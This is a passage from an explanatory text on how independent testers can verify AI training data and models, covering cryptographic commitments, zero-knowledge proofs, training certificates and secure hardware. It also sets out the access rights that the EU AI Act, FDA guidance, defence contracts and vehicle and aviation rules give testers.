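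Totals worked well. The researchers added random noise to the totals to protect individuals. With the full audit sets and moderate noise, every result fell inside the interval. But an auditor who has only totals cannot investigate the cause of a difference.

These models were built from decision trees, and the auditor received fresh records instead of training data, so the percentages do not carry over to the pedestrian detector. Small samples are still a problem for the detector, however. If one training image in 2,000 shows a wheelchair user, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. The tester would learn more from a count over the whole dataset, provided the tester can trust it.

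### Questions that run on the developer's machines

In remote querying, the tester writes the question as a program. The developer runs it on the private data and returns only the answer. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such queries, describes a trial of this method in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. Its partner EleutherAI hosted a private dataset for training a language model.

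The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained text about three biological agents, chosen as stand-ins for more dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed and approved the program, then ran it on more than 200,000 documents. The program gave a document a high score if the document often used a search term that was rare in the other documents. It flagged roughly 60 documents, which EleutherAI inspected before releasing a summary.

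The partners already knew which documents concerned the three agents, so they could measure the search's precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search returned).

| Search term | Precision, per cent | Recall, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79 | 79 |
| RSV | 11 | 60 |
| influenza | 21 | 57 |

This is enough to show that the dataset contains such text, but a count has to be corrected for the search's errors. Suppose a search for wheelchair users had the same precision and recall as the RSV search and returned 100 images. About 11 would show a wheelchair user, and because the search finds only 60 per cent of such images, the dataset would contain about 18. The tester therefore has to measure the search program's precision and recall beforehand on other labelled pictures, as OpenMined also concluded from the trial.

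The evaluator still had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program unchanged on the promised data. OpenMined lists this as a problem for future work. A dishonest developer could, for example, buy 5,000 photographs of wheelchair users, add them to the dataset just before the query, and delete them afterwards.

### Fixing the dataset with a commitment

A commitment prevents such last-minute changes. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number. Anyone with the file can recompute the number, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. For each training example xᵢ, including its label, the developer picks a secret random number rᵢ and publishes

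$$c_i = H(x_i, r_i)$$

The tester can learn nothing useful about the images from the list of these numbers, but would notice if the developer later changed an image or label. The developer must publish the list before learning the tester's questions, because otherwise it could prepare a dataset to suit them.

Without the random numbers, anyone with a photograph could compute its hash and look for it in the list. A developer might leave the numbers out so that a tester can check for leakage by searching the list for every test picture, without showing any to the developer. This check finds only exact copies, because changing one pixel gives a completely different hash.

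A commitment alone does not show what the dataset contains or whether the developer trained on it. Those claims need further proof.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose the tester asks how many of the committed images have the label "wheelchair user". The developer answers "400" and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets the tester verify that the answer is correct for the committed data without learning anything else about the data.

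To make the proof, the developer's software first turns the whole computation into equations. If the computation includes running a neural network, for example, each neuron's output h must be the larger of zero and its sum z. This holds exactly when

$$h\,(h - z) = 0, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z$$

For a sum of 0.5, the equation allows outputs of 0 and 0.5, and the last condition excludes 0. Other equations tie the data to the published commitments.

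The software then packs all the values into polynomials that satisfy a known identity only if every equation holds. The tester's software checks this identity at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so if the degree is a million and there are 2²⁵⁰ possible points, a false identity passes with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁹. Random masking numbers keep the checked values from revealing the data.

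The tester no longer has to trust the developer's arithmetic, but the proof doesn't show that the labels are correct. It would be just as valid if the developer had labelled 400 cyclists as wheelchair users.

#### Proving the training itself

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended such proofs to training. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The developer can then prove answers to questions about the data or the network.

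One of their audits checks for copyright violations. The developer proves that no training image closely resembles a given picture, by comparing visual features that a program extracts from each. The audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. A tester could use the same method to look for near copies of test pictures, which a comparison of hashes would miss. At that price, checking 100,000 training images would cost about $10,000. The developer needs the test pictures to make the proof, so the tester should reveal them only after testing the network.

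Proving the training is much slower. For an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, though checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, one pass over 100,000 images would take one machine more than a year, and training usually takes many passes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that a proof for a complete run could cost as little as $282, but their tasks were small and they calculated the figure without producing all the proofs. The simplified arithmetic lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

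The method also reveals the network's architecture and does not detect harmful examples planted in the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes recent work on proofs of training as early formal definitions and prototypes.

### Cheaper checks of the training record

A tester can get weaker evidence by checking only part of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask the developer for a record containing the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. The tester sees everything and promises to keep it secret, so the method alone does not help an outside tester who cannot be given the data. The paper suggests running the method on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

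The method requires the developer to calculate the random seed from hashes of the training data. Changing one example then changes the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes a false record hard to construct afterwards.

The tester also looks for signs of memorisation. A network usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on held-out ones. For an example d and saved weights W, the score is

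$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

The score should jump in the first copy saved after the network trained on d. If it does not, the developer may have skipped d, and the tester can check by repeating that part of the training.

Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and also on models with up to a billion. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the new checks took about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for training, not counting any repeated training. The checks could detect when a developer had left out examples it claimed to have used. But a tester cannot find secret additions from memorisation scores without knowing which examples to try. Repeating the right part of the training would reveal them, but the tester can still miss a small addition made in a few places. The researchers therefore say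 their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. For the same reason, it would also miss a few leaked test cases.

#### A certificate made during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record training while it runs. At each step, their software stores hashes of the examples and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It links these records in a chain, so a later change to one invalidates the rest. It also reruns randomly selected steps to check that the recorded examples produced the recorded change in the weights.

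The tester receives the resulting certificate and can ask whether the developer used a particular example. This comes closest to what the tester needs to check for leakage, although a hash identifies only exact matches. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory.

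They repeated 1 per cent of the steps. If a developer secretly uses other data in k steps, the chance that none of them is repeated is 0.99ᵏ. This is 99 per cent for one step, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.7 per cent for 500, so the system is much better at catching sustained cheating than a single altered step.

The checking software also runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the developer cannot forge or alter its behaviour. A tester who accepts the certificate has to accept that assumption too.

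#### Proving a score instead

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove how the network was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the tester chooses the test inputs, so the developer can't adapt the network to the test. The developer then proves the network's score on those inputs.

Liang and colleagues estimate that making the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up measurements of separate operations, so a complete proof may take longer. For comparison, they quote about 15 minutes for a single training step of a 10-million-weight image network in Kaizen, an earlier system for proving training.

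This could help a tester who is not allowed to see the weights and suspects the developer of switching networks between the test and the sale. It provides no evidence about the training data, and the developer sees the test inputs.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts the memory and signs a fingerprint of the loaded software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party can trace this signature to the manufacturer, and that NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training.

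This could solve part of the problem OpenMined left open. The tester and developer agree on a program that counts wheelchair users, and the developer runs it in the protected area. The tester can check from the signature that the agreed program was loaded. If the program also recomputes the dataset's commitment, the tester knows that it counted the data the developer committed to. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", which use such hardware to run safety tests so that outsiders don't have to trust the auditor's computers either.

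Training in a protected area is harder because the most widely available protected areas are on ordinary processors, which are often too slow for training large models (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026). That paper proposes a small protected program that leaves the heavy calculation to an unprotected graphics processor and recomputes random parts of it to check it. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses both ordinary and graphics processors to certify properties of the datasets and training of large generative models.

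A tester who relies on secure hardware has to trust its manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. *PAL\*M* cites TEE.fail, a published attack that breaks the hardware's protected areas through a device attached to the computer's memory connection. A developer who owns the computer could attach one, so a machine in a neutral data centre would be safer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only cryptography, and secure hardware where they accept the hardware's guarantees.

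### Checking that a model is close to the best possible

A buyer may also ask whether a developer's model is nearly as good as any model of its type could be. The buyer could find out by collecting enough data to train a rival. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes another method, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied in 2021. A tester questions the developer, whose answers may be false, and checks those answers against a small set of labelled examples. If the check succeeds, the theory guarantees that the model is probably close to the best of its type.

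A sepsis alarm, for example, might sound when a blood reading reaches a threshold. The developer's threshold is wrong for 11 per cent of patients, and the developer claims that no threshold is wrong for fewer than 10 per cent. As evidence, it says that 10 per cent of all patients have sepsis and a reading between 2 and 3, while another 10 per cent don't have sepsis but have a reading between 4 and 5. Any threshold up to 3 gives false alarms for the whole second group, and any higher threshold misses the whole first group. The tester only has to estimate these two shares and the alarm's error rate from a few thousand new patients.

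With one threshold, the tester saves little, because finding a good threshold takes about as many patients as checking one. The saving can be large for more complicated rules. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the problem to identity testing, which checks whether random examples fit a stated distribution. Suppose the developer claims that a million kinds of case are equally common. Estimating all their frequencies would take on the order of a million examples, but checking the claim by counting repeats takes on the order of a thousand. If the claim is true, 1,000 examples should contain about 0.5 matching pairs on average. If only 10,000 kinds occur, all equally common, the average should be about 50.

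For some families of rules, though, checking takes about as many examples as learning. The approach is also far from practical for the pedestrian detector. Nobody can write down how often each possible street image occurs, and nobody knows a short proof that no other network would do better. The specification limits the detector's miss rate, which the tester can measure directly.

### The same data can produce a network that fails

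Even if the developer proves that its data includes 5,000 varied pictures of wheelchair users and none of the test pictures, and that it trained this network on that data, the detector could still miss wheelchair users.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained image classifiers on the same data and found that the resulting networks could differ widely on unusual pictures. Some of these networks could therefore meet a specification while others failed it, even though every true statement about the data would apply to all of them.

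Proofs about the network itself are also narrow. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate covers one stated property on the chosen inputs and does not guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use.

The tester therefore still has to photograph wheelchair users and count how many the detector misses. If the detector misses too many despite the 5,000 training pictures, the developer should check for wrong labels, unsuitable pictures or a training fault before collecting more pictures.

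## What do laws and standards let the tester see?

The tester can get the counts, proofs and certificates described above only if the developer agrees to produce them. A law or contract can oblige the developer to cooperate, but how much cooperation it requires varies greatly between sectors. In the European Union, some products need approval from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has appointed to check products before sale. Elsewhere the tester may be a government agency or a team working for the buyer.

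| Sector | Training data | Weights | Who supplies the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices, biometric systems and other products that need a notified body under the AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, where relevant and necessary | Only as a last resort | The developer, but the notified body must run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate |
| Other high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as hiring software | No outside check before sale | No outside check before sale | The developer |
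| US medical devices | A description | A description | The manufacturer |
| US defence | What the contract secures | What the contract secures | Whoever the contract names |
| Cars | What the contract secures | What the contract secures | Supplier and buyer, as they agree |
| EU aircraft | The aviation authority can review what the applicant relies on | The same | The applicant |

### What a notified body may see

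The first two rows come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Those rules set quality criteria for the training data as well as the finished system, so a notified body cannot approve a network from its outputs alone.

Point 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", where relevant and only as far as the body's task requires. "Validation" here refers to the tuning data. Where appropriate, the body can work through a remote connection with security safeguards, so the data can stay on the developer's computers.

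With such access, a notified body could count the training photographs of older patients. That could settle whether one system in the London study of retinal screening did worse with the oldest patients because its developer had used too few such photographs, a question the study left open. The body could also compare patient ID numbers in the training and test sets to look for leakage, meaning patients who appear in both. It would find it harder to justify copying every photograph.

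Under point 4.4, the body can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The Act does not say where the data for those tests should come from. If the body reuses the developer's test set, any leakage in that set also affects the body's own tests, so it would do better to collect fresh data or keep a hidden collection, as NIST does for face recognition.

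Point 4.5 covers the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, and its conditions are much stricter. The body must need the model and parameters to assess whether the system meets the law, and must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must then make a reasoned request, and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

The Act therefore gives testers access to the data before the weights, whereas testers in most of the research described here had the weights but not the data. This order suits checks for leakage or missing patient groups, but it is awkward for formal verification, which needs the weights from the start. If a requirement must hold for every input in a region, a notified body could argue that testing cannot replace a proof, but the Act does not say whether that argument would justify access to the weights.

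Only point 4.5 has a reservation about trade secrets, so the wording gives a developer less reason to withhold its data than its weights.

If the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the developer has to retrain the network and apply again. A network can fail for this reason even if it performed well in every test. Retraining produces a different network, so the new application also needs new test results.

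### When a supplier holds the data

The AI Act places most of these duties on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a safety component in a regulated product, the provider is the product's manufacturer. A company that buys a network and builds it into a medical device may therefore have to satisfy the notified body about data it has never seen.

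The Act deals with this by requiring the manufacturer and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reworded this rule and added breaches of it to the list of offences that can lead to a fine.

The rule does not mention training data. A manufacturer can argue that it needs some access to the data to show the data's quality, while the supplier can reply that a description is enough. The contract should therefore state that a notified body may inspect the data, and how. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, except for general-purpose AI models, so a manufacturer that downloads an open pedestrian detector cannot use the rule to get help from its supplier.

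Under a related rule, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly stated in advance that nobody may make this change.

### Which systems need a notified body?

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, mapped the Act's assessment procedures onto the products it covers. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part, so nobody outside the company has to see the training data before the system goes on sale.

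Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their provider can assess them itself only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of complying with the law) or common specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, it has to go to a notified body. The EU gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards remain unavailable, more developers will have to open their data.

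Medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products follow the procedures in their own product laws, and the AI Act adds the access rights in points 4.3 to 4.5. But an AI system in such a product becomes high-risk by this route only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this because a product that was harmless without AI may become dangerous with it.

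One example is software made to order for an individual patient. It may guide decisions in which an error could be fatal, yet medical-device law does not require an outside assessment for most custom-made devices. When no such assessment is required, the AI Act's high-risk rules for products do not apply either, and no notified body gets access to the software's training data.

They also objected that several product laws let manufacturers choose a procedure without audits of their quality management, which includes their routines for handling data and changes. The 2026 amendment addresses much of this objection. A notified body that assesses a high-risk product must now examine those routines too, and can visit the premises where the developer designs and tests the system. It must also carry out periodic audits, during which it may run further tests.

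The same amendment took machinery out of this group. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to be reflected does not include Annex VII. If a manufacturer fits the pedestrian detector to a forklift truck, an assessor's access to the training data will therefore depend on the machinery rules.

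#### Investigations after sale

A developer that assesses its own system may still face an investigation later. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices and other regulated products. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine data and take copies. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors, so an outside tester can get access without needing the developer's permission. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

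### Dates and exceptions

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so a medical-device assessor cannot yet rely on Annex VII.

The rules don't apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, if the first unit was sold by then, all later units of the same type and model can also be exempt. A manufacturer that launches a device in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it for years without giving access to its training data under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

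The Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on data, for regulated products where existing product law already gives equal protection. It has to specify where this applies by 2 August 2027, so a reader who checks the Act in 2028 will need those decisions as well as the main text.

#### Data used to look for bias

A developer may process especially sensitive personal data, such as health records or data on ethnic origin, when it strictly needs them to find and correct bias. Among other conditions in the amended Act, no other party may receive or otherwise access the data, and the developer must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

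This is hard to reconcile with the notified body's "full access". A developer of a retinal-screening network might use patients' ethnic origin to compare its miss rates between groups, then add training images for the group with the worst result. A notified body trying to check this comparison may find that the developer was not allowed to share the data or has already deleted them. Neither rule mentions the other. The restriction applies only to data the developer processes under this exception, so it does not necessarily cover every patient record in the training set.

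The tester's safest course is to agree on the comparison before the developer runs it and to require a record of the program, the group sizes and the results. The tester can also measure the miss rates on new patients who have consented to the test.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has proposed that manufacturers describe their data in much more detail, but its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft asks manufacturers to explain how they collected, labelled, stored and managed their training and test data. McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* adds that manufacturers should explain how representative the data are and how independent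 the test data are from the development data.

Test data are "independent" here if they are separate from the data used to build the network, no matter who collected them. A manufacturer might report that it trained a network on scans from three hospitals and tested it on scans from a fourth. An FDA reviewer can judge from that description whether the separation makes sense, but cannot learn from it that 200 patients attended both the first hospital and the fourth.

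The draft's status needs checking before anyone relies on it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on its B-list, for publication "as resources permit", rather than on its A-list of priorities. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The final version is not among the newest entries in FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*, the latest of which dates from 3 December 2025.

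Amador (2025), in *Ecosystem Capabilities for Total Product Lifecycle Oversight of AI/ML Medical Devices*, describes the American system as a two-party relationship in which the manufacturer produces the evidence and the FDA reviews the documents. Amador argues that many manufacturers cannot obtain data from enough hospitals and patient groups, and that only large ones can afford independent testing. He recommends shared testing facilities like those in the EU's TEF-Health network.

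Amador works for a company that sells compliance services, so he has a commercial interest in more testing. But the history of the Epic sepsis model supports his main point, since only a test at an outside hospital exposed the original version's weakness.

### Defence contracts

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams to examine the datasets as well as the models trained on them. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a model's outputs depend on its training data in complex ways. It also warns that systems change so quickly that the results of one test may not apply to the next version.

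The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, help make its requirements testable, and use formal methods alongside physical tests. It also includes contracting among the topics testers have to discuss with colleagues in other fields. Contracting matters because the guidebook is addressed to government teams, and a supplier has to open its data only if a contract or another binding rule requires it.

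Joining early also strengthens the government's bargaining position. Before signing, it can make access to the data a condition of the purchase, whereas a supplier that has already won the contract can refuse or charge extra. Some evidence is available only if the buyer asks for it early, such as a record of the training made as it happens.

For a drone that has to recognise vehicles, the contract might give the government the labelling instructions, a count of training images for each type of terrain, the weights, and the right to test every new version. It should also say who owns the test images and forbid the supplier from training on them. Otherwise, the government pays for a new test set that it can use only once.

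### Cars and aircraft

Jacobs and colleagues explain that the AI Act's assessment procedures do not currently apply to certain products, including vehicles. No notified body will therefore use Annex VII to examine the pedestrian detector in a car. Future vehicle rules are meant to take the Act's requirements into account, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for this.

The car maker and its supplier therefore settle access in their development interface agreement. They can base the agreement on Automotive SPICE, the car industry's scheme for rating how suppliers develop systems. Its 2023 edition added processes for training and testing networks and for managing their data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats datasets as part of the safety work. An assessor who applies either document needs evidence from the supplier, but neither is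 a law that can force the supplier to hand over its images.

It makes sense for the supplier to be responsible for the training data, since it knows how it labelled the images, and for the buyer to be responsible for the final test data, since it knows where it will sell the car. If the supplier also provides the test set, it may omit the same people it omitted from the training data, such as wheelchair users, and the test would not reveal the gap.

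The 2026 amendment lets EU countries permit real-world trials of AI in vehicles, aircraft and now machinery before the product goes on sale. The developer must agree on a test plan with the authorities. These trials could supply useful new recordings, but the developer runs them, so an outside tester would still need permission to use the results.

Aviation has its own regulator. The amendment requires the EU to take the AI Act's requirements, including those on data quality, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation. It leaves the existing approval system in place and does not bring in notified bodies. Under the EU's aircraft-certification rules, an applicant must let the authority review data related to how the applicant shows compliance, and let it carry out or witness tests.

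For the collision-avoidance networks, an applicant who claims that a network reproduces the lookup table has to show the authority the table, which is also the training data. An airline's consultant has no right to see the table and would have to negotiate for access. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers how companies develop and document learned components for aircraft. Both are written mainly for the applicant, who has to produce the evidence.

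### ISO/IEC standards

International standards help testers decide how to test and show that they are competent. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, for example, describes methods for testing AI-based systems, including metamorphic testing and comparison with a second system. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series also covers AI testing. These standards are binding only when a law or contract requires them, and describing test methods does not oblige anyone to give testers what they need to use them.

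Other standards apply to the testing organisation. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, when a notified body follows Annex VII. For some product laws they prefer ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, and then ask for extra product knowledge. Notified bodies with the same right to see a dataset may therefore differ in how well they can examine it.

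The amended AI Act addresses part of this problem by recording which kinds of AI each notified body may assess. It has separate codes for systems that process structured data, such as a table of blood readings, and for those that process images and video. A body with experience only of structured data should not assess a network that screens retinal images.

### Trade secrets and access

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping their training data secret. A dataset can cost more to build than the network trained on it, and a notified body may also work for the developer's competitors.

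Testers argue that they need access to the training data because they cannot answer some questions from a network's outputs, such as whether an old test set has leaked into that data. The AI Act also sets legal requirements for data quality, and an assessor who never sees the data has to take the developer's word that it meets them.

The tester and the developer can often both get what they need if the tester's programs run on the developer's computers to answer questions about the data. A developer can fairly object to handing over 100,000 street images, but has little reason to refuse a supervised count of the wheelchair users in them. The Act's provision for remote access is consistent with this approach.

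Weights are harder to protect, because a 100-megabyte pedestrian detector fits on a memory stick and a copy works as well as the original. This may explain why the Act restricts access to the weights more tightly than access to the data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers analyse the weights without being able to copy them, which would address much of that concern. Allowing access to the weights only as a last resort seems too strict for a network on which lives depend, because it delays any formal proof.

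The assessor might also not ask for the data. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The developer chooses its notified body and must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. It therefore cannot apply to several at once, but it could still avoid a body with a reputation for demanding data.

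The high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect, so no one knows how often notified bodies will use these rights or how often developers will resist. A developer that refuses will take a considerable risk, because a notified body must withhold the certificate if it cannot establish that the system meets the Act.

Participation in voluntary tests has been mixed. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition covered algorithms from many developers, but most of the companies invited to the London study of retinal screening did not take part. Neither study required training data, so protecting it cannot have been the only reason companies stayed away. A buyer who wants an independent test should therefore write it into the contract, even if the developer won't have to share its training data.
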